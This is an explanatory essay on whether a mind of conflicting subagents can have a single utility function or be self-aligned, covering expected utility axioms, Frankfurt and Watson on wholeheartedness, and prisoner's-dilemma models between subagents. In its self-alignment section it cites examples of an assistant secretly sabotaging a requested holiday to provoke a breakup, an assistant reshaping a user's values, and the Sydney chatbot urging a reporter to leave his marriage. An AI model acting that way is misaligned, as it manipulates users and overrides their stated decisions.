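# Can a mind made of conflicting subagents be self-aligned, and does expected utility theory apply to it?

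## Expected utility theory and the idea of subagents

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome of an option, weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. This assumes the agent has a single set of utilities, which many people do not obviously have. For example, a translator with a free evening may want both to finish a chapter and to rest, and whichever she chooses, she still feels the other wish. We could describe her mind as made of subagents, which are parts with their own preferences. We can still ask precisely whether she has a single utility function, because in the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which patterns of preference such a function can represent.

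Someone who wants two things can still have a single utility function. A shopper who wants bread to be both cheap and good can have one in which price trades off against quality, and the translator may have one in which hours of work trade off against hours of rest. Whether she does depends on whether her preferences are consistent across all the choices she could face, including choices between gambles.

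### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each; a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome, and a lottery may have other lotteries among its prizes. Write A ≽ B when the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B when she strictly prefers A, and A ~ B when she is indifferent. Write pA + (1 − p)B for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. An agent is VNM-rational when her preferences satisfy four axioms, which Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, states in roughly this form:

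- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. She can rank every pair, ties included.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Continuity*: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. She will give up the middling option for a high enough chance of the best one, and will keep it if the risk of the worst is too high.
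- *Independence*: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both options, with the same probability, never changes which she prefers.

Completeness is a more demanding requirement on some accounts of preference than on others. If preferences are dispositions to choose, as many economists hold, they are automatically complete, since a person who must choose will choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one thing is better than another. On that view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out, a person may have no judgement about some pairs. Having no judgement differs from indifference, which is itself a judgement.

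Continuity is more plausible than it first looks. Many people would say they would accept no risk of death for $10, yet they cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Independence has drawn more criticism, because people often violate it in ways that do not look irrational.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that

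A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B), where EU(L) = Σ pᵢ · u(oᵢ),

and pᵢ is the probability that lottery L gives to outcome oᵢ. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation: any other function u′ that does the same job has the form u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than zero. The choice of zero and of unit is therefore arbitrary, as it is with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The translator's evening shows where the numbers come from. Suppose it can end with the chapter finished (F), with her rested (R), or with neither, after hours of dithering at the desk (D), and that she ranks them F ≻ R ≻ D. Let u(F) = 1 and u(D) = 0, and suppose she must choose between R for certain and the lottery pF + (1 − p)D. By continuity, she prefers the lottery when p is close enough to 1 and R when p is close enough to 0. By independence, the lottery becomes more attractive to her as p rises, so she is indifferent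 at exactly one value of p. If that value is 3/4, then u(R) = 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 0.75, which places rest three quarters of the way from dithering to a finished chapter. If we had set u(D) = 1 and u(F) = 5 instead, u(R) would be 4, and the numbers would represent the same preferences.

The same indifference determines how she values more complicated gambles. Consider a lottery with a 0.3 chance of F, a 0.4 chance of R and a 0.3 chance of D. She regards R as exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of F and a 1/4 chance of D, so by independence she can swap one for the other. This leaves a 0.6 chance of F and a 0.4 chance of D, which has a utility of 0.6. The expected-utility formula gives the same answer directly, 0.3 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.75 + 0.3 · 0. She should therefore prefer a certain evening of rest, at 0.75, to this gamble.

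A ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine which option has the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry but encumbered 5, and walking free and dry 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, which preferences over lotteries reveal.

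Those sizes are meaningful only on one agent's scale. The translator's 0.75 for rest is relative to her own best and worst outcomes. If a part of her that wants to work and a part that wants to rest each had its own utility function, a 0.75 on both scales would not show that the two parts cared equally. Comparing the two scales requires an assumption that the theorem does not provide.

The theorem restricts the structure of preferences but not their content, so a person can satisfy every axiom while giving away all she owns. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* treats maximising expected utility as a standard for assessing the results of decision procedures. An agent can meet this standard without calculating expected utility or even having the concept. She might decide by habit, or by arguing with herself, and still show the same pattern of choices as a maximiser.

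The axioms do not specify what counts as an outcome, and whether someone's choices are consistent can depend on this. Suppose the translator chooses work over rest on Monday and rest over work on Tuesday. She has reversed herself if the outcomes are just "work" and "rest", but she may have been consistent if "rest after a day off" and "rest after a day's work" are different outcomes. The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity in a similar way, arguing that the description of an option should include the context of the choice where that context really affects the option. But someone who can add unlimited detail to outcomes can make any behaviour look consistent, and the axioms then exclude nothing. So whoever asks whether a person has one utility function first has to settle which differences between outcomes she may care about.

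Once the descriptions are fixed, few patterns of choice are consistent. Suppose an agent chooses from every pair among ten options. There are 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵ possible patterns of choice, or about 35 trillion. Only 3,628,800 of these, about one in ten million, match a ranking of the ten options from best to worst.

### Savage's theory

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the probabilities in each lottery are given. Outside games of chance they rarely are, and the translator must judge for herself how likely her publisher is to extend the deadline. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases in a book first published in 1954. Decision theorists call the result subjective expected utility, or SEU.

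Savage separated what an agent is uncertain about from what she cares about. A *state* is a complete description of the world in every respect that matters to the problem, and an *event* is a set of states. A *consequence* is what happens to the agent, the thing she values. An *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. The translator's problem then looks like this:

| | Publisher extends the deadline | Deadline holds |
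|---|---|---|
| Work tonight | tired, chapter on time | tired, chapter on time |
| Rest tonight | rested, chapter on time | rested, chapter late |

Suppose she gives utility 1 to being rested with the chapter on time, 0 to being rested with it late, and 0.6 to being tired with it on time. Working has an expected utility of 0.6 whatever the publisher does, and resting has an expected utility equal to the probability she gives to an extension. She should rest only if she thinks an extension is more than 60 per cent likely. In general, the expected utility of an act f is U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), summed over the states s.

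Savage derived both P and u from preferences alone. His sure-thing principle is the counterpart of independence. In *The sure-thing principle*, Savage illustrated it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he concludes that he should buy without knowing who will win. In the formal version, if two acts yield the same consequence in some states, replacing it with another shared consequence must not change the preference between the acts, so only the states in which the acts differ can matter.

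Savage then derives probabilities from preferences between bets. If the translator would rather bet on the publisher extending the deadline than on rain tomorrow, for the same prize, she counts as thinking the extension more likely. This inference requires that the size of the prize not affect which event she would rather bet on, and that a consequence be worth the same to her in whichever state it occurs. Savage made both conditions axioms. He also assumed that she is not indifferent between everything, and that she can divide the states finely enough for her comparisons to yield exact probabilities. An agent who satisfies all the axioms has a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformation.

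The derivation requires preferences over a great many acts, including bizarre ones such as an act that brings total bliss to everyone in every state, even states in which a meteor has wiped out the human race. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected to such acts in 1965, and later repairs have weakened the assumption, but it is still strong. A second requirement matters more for a divided mind. Savage's agent has one probability function as well as one utility function, so disagreement among her parts about the facts calls her unity into question as much as disagreement about what is good.

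Savage (1972) left it rather open who or what the agent is. *Foundations of Statistics* calls it "the person", but remarks that a theory of this kind might also apply to families, corporations or nations, and might even apply to them better. A corporation contains people who want different things. If it can count as one agent when its decisions fit the axioms, then conflicting parts do not by themselves disqualify a mind from being one agent either.

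### What calling a part a subagent commits one to

A subagent is a component of a mind that can usefully be described as having its own preferences. Calling the translator's wish for rest a subagent means claiming that it ranks a range of options, that its ranking is stable enough to support predictions, and that a description of her that includes this part explains more than one that leaves it out. The label does not imply that the part is conscious, that it has a location in the brain, or that its preferences satisfy the four axioms. Much of the theory does assume that subagents' preferences satisfy the axioms, because this keeps the mathematics tractable.

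A person can have several rankings without having several subagents. The economist Amartya Sen proposed in 1977 that three rankings describe a person best: one for narrow self-interest, one that also includes sympathy for others, and one for commitments that may go against both. A single decision-maker could consult all three. The rankings begin to look like subagents when each independently influences what the person does.

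Two claims about subagents are easy to confuse. The modelling claim is that a system's behaviour can be represented as the behaviour of a committee. The mechanical claim is that the system really contains separate optimisers, each pushing towards what it prefers. *Why Not Subagents?* grew out of the question of what utility function the world's financial markets have, and the mechanical claim is clearly true of those markets. The essay recalls an earlier argument that a market of utility-maximising traders can be inexploitable, meaning that nobody can lead it through trades to a sure loss, and still have no utility function of its own. Which trades the market will accept depends on how it reached its present position, so its implied preferences are incomplete. The argument also makes the converse claim, that any inexploitable system with incomplete preferences can be represented as a committee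 of utility maximisers.

That reverse step yields only a way to represent the choices. Suppose the translator stays at her desk when offered the sofa, and stays on the sofa when offered the desk, although she would leave either for a weekend by the sea. A committee of two, one member for work and one for rest, would behave this way if any change needed both members' consent. So would a person with no inner division who does not know which she would enjoy more, or who has not had time to think about it. Observers of a market can find the traders, but here they have only the choices, which fit all of these explanations.

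Critics conclude that the representation proves too little about real minds. People who speak of subagents usually mean parts that compete and bargain, and a pattern of unranked options falls well short of showing that such parts exist. Defenders reply that the same has always been true of expected utility theory. Bales, who writes about artificial general intelligence, distinguishes an agent that explicitly computes expected utilities from one that acts as if it did. He adopts the second reading because it takes no position on internal structure and is enough to predict behaviour. Jean Hampton, Lyle Zynda, and Christopher Meacham with Jonathan Weisberg have argued that being representable by a probability and a utility function is different from having them. The same preferences also fit an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability and who does not maximise expected utility.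 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants the point, but suggests that the expected-utility reading is still the best explanation of why someone has such preferences.

The reply works against anyone who accepts as-if utilities but rejects as-if committees only because nobody has observed their members. It does not support the mechanical claim, and it limits what anyone can infer from the model. Real committee members can make deals, such as giving way tonight in return for getting their way tomorrow. If the translator stays put because she lacks information, there are no members inside her who could make such a deal, even if the committee model predicts her evenings well. Evidence for separate optimisers would have to come from something other than the pattern of choices, such as an intervention that weakened one part and left the other pursuing its own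 ends as before.

A single utility function is equally weak evidence that a mind has no parts. If the translator's wish to work overrides her wish to rest every evening, her choices can satisfy all four axioms with a utility function that gives rest no weight, even though part of her still wants to rest.

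## What it means for a divided mind to be self-aligned

The translator who works every evening against her wish to rest may have a utility function, yet it seems odd to say that she simply does what she wants. We can state the problem using a term from research on artificial intelligence, where people call a system aligned when it does what another system, usually a person or a group, wants. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, point out that this makes alignment a relation between two systems. A relation is reflexive if everything stands in that relation to itself, which is true of "is as tall as" but not of "is taller than". A mind is self-aligned if it stands in the alignment relation to itself, meaning that it does what it wants.

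Whether a mind with parts does what it wants depends on what "wants" means. Kulveit and Hadshar describe such a mind with a toy model that has three components:

- a set of parts with different goals, some of which we can usefully describe as agents;
- a world model that all the parts share, so that they agree about what each action would lead to;
- an aggregation rule, written Σ, which turns what the parts want into actions, given the world model.

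They then offer three candidates for what the whole wants: the output of the aggregation rule, what the individual parts want, and the output of a Pareto-optimal aggregation rule. An option is Pareto-optimal if every available option that is better for one part is worse for another.

### Three readings of one evening

Suppose one part of the translator wants to work and another wants to rest. She can spend the evening working, resting, splitting her time between the two, or dithering at her desk, which yields one poor page and very little rest. From best to worst, the work part ranks these options as work, split, dither, rest, and the rest part ranks them as rest, split, dither, work.

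Suppose also that her aggregation rule gives control to whichever wish is stronger at the moment. When she starts translating, the wish to rest grows, and when she rests, the wish to work on the chapter grows. She dithers all evening, although both parts would have preferred to divide the evening between work and rest. As in the prisoner's dilemma, parts that each pursue their own ends can produce such a result without any of them making a mistake.

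On the *output reading*, she wants whatever her aggregation rule produces. Her rule produced dithering, so she wanted to dither, and she did. She would have been just as self-aligned if she had worked or rested, because the model defines her actions as the rule's output. This reading makes self-alignment trivial and hides changes that most people would count as losses. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine someone who asks an AI assistant to help them be more productive. They also care about friends, family, sport and art, and the assistant could increase their working hours by making them stop caring about these. Their rule would then produce work and they would work, still perfectly self-aligned on this reading.

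The output reading has more content if plans also count as outputs. If the translator resolves in the morning to work that evening but then rests, her action doesn't match an earlier output of her own rule. Most people would call this weakness of will, but the reading gives no reason to favor her earlier plan over her later action.

On the *parts reading*, she wants what her parts want. Taken strictly, this requires an evening that every part ranks first. No such evening exists, so she cannot be self-aligned until one of her parts changes its ranking. A looser version requires only that her actions serve the parts' wishes well on the whole, but someone then has to work out what would serve them, and the answer may go against her own way of deciding. In Kulveit and Hadshar's example, a person asks an AI assistant to choose a nice holiday destination for a trip with a partner. The assistant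 simulates years of the person's inner dialogue, concludes that the person would, on reflection, want to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. The assistant may have understood the parts correctly, but the person had decided on a nice holiday.

On the *Pareto reading*, she wants what a Pareto-optimal rule would produce. Dithering fails this test because both parts prefer splitting the evening. This result fits the ordinary sense that something went wrong. Splitting the evening passes, and so do working throughout and resting throughout, since any change from either would make the part that favors it worse off. Different Pareto-optimal rules would choose differently among these three evenings, so the reading does not determine what she wants until we specify a rule.

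| How she spends the evening | Output reading | Parts reading, taken strictly | Pareto reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | self-aligned | not self-aligned | self-aligned |
| Resting | self-aligned | not self-aligned | self-aligned |
| Splitting it | self-aligned | not self-aligned | self-aligned |
| Dithering | self-aligned | not self-aligned | not self-aligned |

Kulveit and Hadshar first claim that humans are not self-aligned under whatever meaning of alignment a given proposal implies. The output reading is a counterexample, because nobody can fail to be self-aligned under it. It fits better with their weaker claim that, under most existing definitions, a person either isn't self-aligned or isn't clearly self-aligned.

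Kulveit and Hadshar apply the same analysis to a real conversation, in which Microsoft's chatbot Sydney declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter and tried to persuade him to leave his marriage. The reporter presumably wanted to stay with his wife, but he arguably also wanted a shocking story that his peers would remember, and he got one. Microsoft may have been divided too, since part of a company may want attention while another part worries about bad publicity. They argue that anyone who leaves open what a divided system wants can interpret almost any behaviour as serving it. They are not claiming that Sydney was well aligned.

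### Having a utility function without being self-aligned, and the reverse

To compare self-alignment with having a utility function, we need a reading that some divided minds satisfy and others do not. A moderate version of the parts reading will do. Let a mind count as self-aligned if it never moves from its present situation to one that some part ranks lower, or in other words never overrides a part. All four combinations are then possible:

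- *A utility function, and self-aligned.* The translator's two parts both rank the split evening first, because she translates badly when tired and cannot relax with nothing done. If they also agree about every other option and every gamble, and their shared preferences satisfy the four axioms, she has one utility function and overrides neither part.
- *A utility function, but not self-aligned.* The work part decides everything. It gets her off the sofa every evening, although the rest part would rather stay, and her choices fit the work part's utility function.
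- *No utility function, but self-aligned.* Every change needs the consent of both parts, so she overrides neither, but her preferences between desk and sofa are incomplete. The essay *Why Subagents?* has a similar example about pizza, in which a committee's preference between pepperoni and mushrooms is to keep whichever it currently has.
- *No utility function, and not self-aligned.* The parts take turns in control. The rest part moves her from the desk to the sofa, and the work part then moves her back. Each move overrides one of the parts, and no ranking of desk and sofa fits all the moves.

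Whether a mind is self-aligned when its work part decides everything depends on the moderate parts reading. On the Pareto reading, it is self-aligned because a full evening of work is Pareto-optimal.

This is a problem for a proposal to redefine coherence. Its defenders think that a mind made of parts becomes more coherent as its internal procedure for reaching consensus gets closer to the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes. They contrast such a mind with an agent that values an apple 1 per cent more than an orange and, when offered the choice a million times, takes a million apples and no oranges. They point out that a person with selfish and unselfish motives cannot satisfy both by always acting on one. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because a single utility function can assign less value to the thousandth apple than to the first, and an agent with such a function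 would take some of each fruit.

The more serious difficulty is that giving all the influence to one part is also Pareto optimal. A defender of the proposal concedes this, but calls such a person deranged and obsessive, and hopes for actions that reflect a broad consensus. That hope is about how the parts should share the gains, which Pareto optimality does not determine. Seeking consensus can also make a mind less active, because when the parts truly disagree, there may be no action with broad support.

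### Wholeheartedness and governance

So far every part of the mind has had a say, but a person may have good reason to exclude some parts. Frankfurt (2005) argues in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* that a desire by itself presents a person with the problem of whether to identify with it or reject it, not with a reason to act. If she identifies with the desire, she gives it some place among her priorities, however low. Frankfurt calls the desires she rejects outlawed, and they get no place at all.

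Frankfurt's example is a father who has a sudden impulse to kill the son he loves. Frankfurt holds that the father has no reason to do so, not even a weak one outweighed by his love. If an outlawed desire prevails anyway, it governs the person as a tyrant would, without authority. A person's will is free when he is moved by the desire he wants to be moved by. He is wholehearted when he also has no higher-order desire that conflicts with it.

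Frankfurt's account can therefore distinguish between two translators who make identical choices, both working every evening. One regards her wish to rest as mere laziness, wants it to have no influence, and may be wholehearted. The other also identifies with her wish to rest and would like it to move her sometimes, so her will is divided. A utility function fitted to their choices would be the same for both. Frankfurt adds that this unity of will is purely structural. It doesn't depend on what a person wants or whether it matters to her, so even someone flicking away a crumb can do so with a perfectly free will.

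An earlier version of this account appeared in 1971. Watson (1975) objected in *Free Agency* that a desire about desires is still a desire. If the translator wants to rest and also wants that wish not to move her, the second desire only adds to the conflict, and she may not care which desire wins. Frankfurt had tried to stop the regress to ever higher desires by letting a person commit decisively to one desire, so that no question about higher orders remained. Watson found this arbitrary because it did not explain why the translator's commitment was more her own than the desire it rejected.

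Watson instead located the division between what a person values and what moves her. Her values are the ends and principles she would defend in a cool and honest moment, and she is free to the extent that they determine what she does. This suggests a fourth reading of what the translator wants, on which she is self-aligned if she spends the evening as she judges best, all things considered. The reading works only if her values yield such a judgement. Watson allowed that a person might have more than one evaluative standpoint, and he was inclined to think that a severe enough split would amount to having no standpoint at all.

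Wholeheartedness does not guarantee a coherent ordering either. In later work, Frankfurt relied on decisions to embrace one desire over another. In the lecture notes *Identification*, Holton (2009) asks what happens if someone decides for A over B, B over C and C over A. Suppose the translator decides for work over rest, rest over seeing friends, and seeing friends over work, and outlaws the losing desire each time. If she compares work with rest first, she outlaws rest, then outlaws work in favor of seeing friends. If she starts with rest and friends, she ends up with work, and if she starts with friends and work, she ends up with rest. Her final commitment depends on the order of the comparisons. Judging each desire separately does not solve the problem, because the desires she accepts may still conflict.

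The philosopher Michael Bratman argues for a closer link between coherence and self-governance. Drawing on Frankfurt, he holds that self-governance requires a place where one stands, and that someone whose intentions are inconsistent or incoherent lacks such a place. Brunero raises two objections to this approach in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*. Even if the approach succeeds, it does not establish completeness. The translator who stays wherever she happens to be has left two options unranked, but her intentions do not conflict.

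*The Mind as an Operating System* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes that agency needs governance rather than unity. An operating system schedules programs and controls their access to resources, but does not do their work. The abstract holds that the self similarly regulates how the mind's subsystems compete and cooperate, but does not originate their motives. On this view, the self's decisions are the person's own only while the "affective core" keeps its access to the executive position.

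The most serious failure is then capture, in which a configuration that a person absorbed from caregivers and culture, or built as a defence, governs in the person's place. The abstract's example is a high-functioning person who systematically harms others, gives an irreproachable account of his life, and feels no distress. His experience is fully coherent and feels authentic to him, so he is a harder case than the overworked translator, who can feel that she wants to rest. Frankfurt might well count him as wholehearted, because what matters to Frankfurt is a person's present effort to manage himself, not how his desires arose.

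The idea of capture explains how someone could feel whole without being self-aligned. But it depends on giving the affective core special authority, and Watson's objection applies here too, because that authority requires an explanation of why the core represents the person better than the other components do. The abstract also includes the prediction that people under the same kind of governance will share neural and behavioural signatures even when their psychiatric diagnoses differ, but it reports no data on this.

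### Preferences about preferences

The translator might try to settle the conflict by asking which of her wishes she wants to prevail. Her answer would be a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences. Kulveit and Hadshar object that naive appeals to meta-preferences only move the problem up a level. Watson had doubted that higher-order desires have any special authority. Kulveit and Hadshar doubt that they yield a single answer, because a person's preferences and meta-preferences may settle into several equilibria, perhaps infinitely many. Each equilibrium is a fixed point, a state that further reflection leaves unchanged.

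A small model shows how this can happen. Let w be the weight that the translator gives to work, from 0 for none to 1 for all, with the remainder going to rest. She reflects on what the weight should be, but she does so with a mind in which work already has weight w, and this affects her conclusion. Suppose that reflection changes the weight to

f(w) = 3w² − 2w³.

The fixed points, where f(w) = w, are 0, ½ and 1. If she starts at 0.6, one round of reflection takes her to 0.648, and further rounds bring her closer to 1. If she starts at 0.4, she moves to 0.352 and then down towards 0. She stays balanced only if she starts at exactly ½. Two translators who begin with nearly the same mixed feelings can therefore end up devoted to opposite things, and each will endorse the result.

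Charlie Steiner replied in a comment on the essay that we should expect this. There are many ways to model a human as having preferences, so there will be many stable outcomes, and any process said to have only one must favour some answer at some point. He thinks many of the outcomes are good and none is the single right one. People need a process of reasoning that they can trust by their own standards.

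Kulveit answered that he worried less about the number of fixed points than about people ending up in a bad place because they don't understand the process they have set up. He would trust a group of humans to deliberate about the problem for thousands of years, but not a series of increasingly powerful language models to deliberate for an equivalent time and decide how to train their successors.

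Steiner is right that having several acceptable outcomes is not in itself a defect, since a person may have several good lives open to her. But his test is hard for a divided mind to apply. The translator who starts at 0.6 might approve of every small step towards work and still be dismayed to learn that they lead to a life without rest. Her parts may also disagree about which processes to trust. She cannot judge a process by her present standards unless she knows roughly where it leads, so Kulveit's concern is more pressing.

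Even giving every part more time to think may favor some parts over others, because, as Kulveit and Hadshar note, some values are harder to compute. The translator may need little thought to satisfy her wish to rest, while her wish to translate well requires her to judge what a good translation would be. If both parts had much more capacity to think and then bargained again, the balance between them could shift for reasons unrelated to how much she cares about either. The shared world model raises a similar problem, since a theorem by the researcher Andrew Critch implies that parts with different beliefs may lose influence by predicting badly.

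## Two subagents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

The translator dithered all evening because each of her two parts pursued its own end, and both lost by it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Two players can each cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A part of the translator cooperates when it settles for half the evening and defects when it presses for all of it. If only one part presses, it gets the whole evening, and if both press, she dithers. The table gives the payoffs, with the work part's first.

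| | Rest part cooperates | Rest part defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Work part cooperates** | 3, 3 (she splits the evening) | 0, 5 (she rests) |
| **Work part defects** | 5, 0 (she works) | 1, 1 (she dithers) |

The two parts' payoffs are on separate scales, but we only need to compare a part's own payoffs to work out what it will do.

If the parts meet only once, both will defect. By defecting, the work part gets 5 instead of 3 if the rest part cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the rest part defects. The rest part faces the same choice, so both press for the whole evening and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing its own move alone. A promise to cooperate would not help, since each part would gain by breaking it whether or not the other kept its word.

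### Repeating the game

A person's parts interact day after day, so each can make its behaviour depend on what the other did before. Suppose the game has no known last round. If the parts knew which round was last, both would defect in it, which would leave them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Suppose also that each part multiplies a payoff by a discount factor d, between 0 and 1, for every round it has to wait, so a more impatient part has a lower d.

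Let both parts follow a simple rule: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. A part that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

A part that defects today gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 1/2. At d = 0.6, cooperation is worth 7.5 and defection 6.5. At d = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.7. The threat is credible because once both parts are defecting, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

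Permanent defection is a harsh response to a single lapse. A part that plays tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's previous move, so it forgives as soon as the other cooperates again. But this milder threat requires more patience. Against tit-for-tat, a part could alternate between defecting and cooperating, which would earn it 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total value of 5/(1 − d²). Steady cooperation is worth at least as much only if d is at least 2/3.

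### Many stable patterns

Patient parts can sustain other patterns besides cooperation. The folk theorem covers any pair of average payoffs that the parts can reach by alternating among the four outcomes, provided each part averages more than it can guarantee itself. If d is close enough to 1, some pair of strategies produces those averages, and neither part can gain by abandoning its strategy at any point. Here a part can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting, so the theorem applies to any pattern that gives both parts more than 1 on average. Permanent mutual defection is also stable, however patient the parts are.

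The next table gives examples, with averages per evening. The last column shows how patient both parts must be if they punish any departure with permanent defection.

| Pattern | Work part's average | Rest part's average | Smallest d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split every evening | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Work one evening, rest the next | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Work three evenings, rest the fourth | 3.75 | 1.25 | about 0.87 |
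| Dither every evening | 1 | 1 | any |

Taking turns requires less patience than splitting. On an evening when the rest part gives way, it gets 0 now, 5 tomorrow, 0 the day after, and so on, which is worth 5d/(1 − d²). If it refused, both parts would press from then on and it would get 1 every evening, worth 1/(1 − d). Giving way is at least as good when 5d ≥ 1 + d, or d ≥ 1/4. So when d is 0.4, this threat can keep the parts taking turns, though it can't keep them splitting the evening.

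When the translator works three evenings out of four, her rest part accepts the pattern because it gets slightly more than it would from open conflict. The pattern is also wasteful. If she worked three evenings in eight and split each of the other five between work and rest, the work part would still average 3.75, and the rest part's average would rise to 1.875. Both patterns are stable when the parts are patient enough, so a stable pattern can still be wasteful or unfair.

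So the subagents' utilities do not determine what the whole does. Two translators could have parts with the same payoffs and the same patience, yet lead quite different lives because their parts have come to expect different things of each other. An aggregation rule that takes only utilities as input is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies which stable pattern the parts settle on.

### The ordering an observer would infer

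Someone who sees only how the translator spends her evenings might treat each one as a choice among the four evenings in the first table, and try to infer a ranking. If she dithers every evening because both parts always defect, her behaviour fits a ranking with dithering on top. A utility function that gives dithering 1 and everything else 0 would represent it, and such preferences satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

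She looks coherent, but both parts would rather split the evening, so she is not self-aligned on the Pareto reading. She still passes the weaker test, which requires only that she never move to a situation that some part ranks lower, because she never moves. An assistant that mistook the inferred ranking for her wishes would help her dither. A rule that required both parts' consent, or that added or multiplied their utilities, would instead rank splitting above dithering.

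The inference fails because nothing in her mind ever chose among the four evenings. Each part chose between two moves, and the evening was the joint result. If a friend proposed a fixed timetable for a divided evening, and each part could only accept it or go on dithering, both would accept. Her choice would then contradict the ranking inferred from a year of dithering. To predict what she will do, the observer needs to know how the options are presented to each part, as well as what the options are.

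The same parts can produce opposite results without changing their preferences or strategies. Suppose both threaten permanent defection and have cooperated for a hundred evenings, so the observer concludes that she likes splitting the evening best. On the next evening the work part presses for everything by mistake, and she dithers every evening from then on.

If both parts play tit-for-tat, a single mistake instead makes them take turns defecting. When the work part defects by accident, the payoffs are (5, 0). The next evening, the rest part copies that defection while the work part copies the rest part's earlier cooperation, so the payoffs are (0, 5). She alternates between working and resting until another mistake breaks the pattern, and each part averages 2.5 instead of 3.

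Another mistake can return both parts to splitting the evening, if the part that was about to defect cooperates, or leave both defecting until the next mistake, if the part that was about to cooperate defects. When mistakes in either direction are rare and equally likely, in the long run she splits about a quarter of her evenings, dithers through a quarter and alternates on half, so each part averages 2.25. Rarer mistakes make each phase last longer but leave these proportions unchanged.

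No strict ranking of the four evenings fits this behaviour, because she faces the same options each time and picks differently depending on what happened before. A ranking with ties for first place could fit an alternation between work and rest, but it would fit any other sequence of the two equally well. We could check whether she is indifferent by paying her slightly more for evenings of work. An indifferent person would then work every evening, while two parts playing tit-for-tat would keep alternating.

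The observer can restore consistency by treating whole histories, rather than single evenings, as the outcomes to rank. But ten evenings have 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) possible histories, and she never faces the same one twice. Some ranking will therefore fit whatever she has done so far, but it won't predict what she does on the eleventh evening.

A more modest description predicts each evening from the previous one alone. After a split she splits, after work she rests, after rest she works, and after dithering she dithers. This rule can be tested, but we can understand why it holds only by looking at the two strategies behind it. In this case the model with two subagents explains more than a ranking attributed to her as a whole.

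### Subagents that can read each other

So far, each part has been able to judge the other only by its past behaviour. Parts of one mind may know more about each other than strangers would. If, before acting, each can see how the other makes decisions, they may be able to cooperate even in a single round.

Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 for computer programs. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then returns a move. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains that a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing which program to submit. The moves the programs return need not be an equilibrium of the original game.

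The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. With our payoffs, two copies get 3 each. If one player switched to any other program, the remaining copy would defect and the player who switched would get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. But adding even an irrelevant comment to one copy would make both defect, because the programs would no longer match. The program would not help the translator either, since her work part and her rest part are not copies of each other.

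A more robust approach is for each program to simulate the other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies the simulated opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one simulated program cooperates outright and ends the chain. Every program further up the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate.

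The small probability of unconditional cooperation also limits how much an opponent can exploit the program. If ε is 0.1, a player who always defects gets 5 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.4. A player who cooperates gets 3. With our payoffs, defecting only now and then also does no better than cooperating, as long as ε is at most 1/3.

Simulation becomes harder with more subagents. If each of three programs simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for a small ε they can multiply without end. A mind with many subagents would need a way for them to predict each other with fewer simulations.

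Programs can also reason about each other without running each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses provability logic, the study of what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, to analyze a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. If there were a proof that two such programs both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. The programs can prove this conditional statement. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can prove the statement itself. The programs can therefore prove that they both cooperate, so they do.

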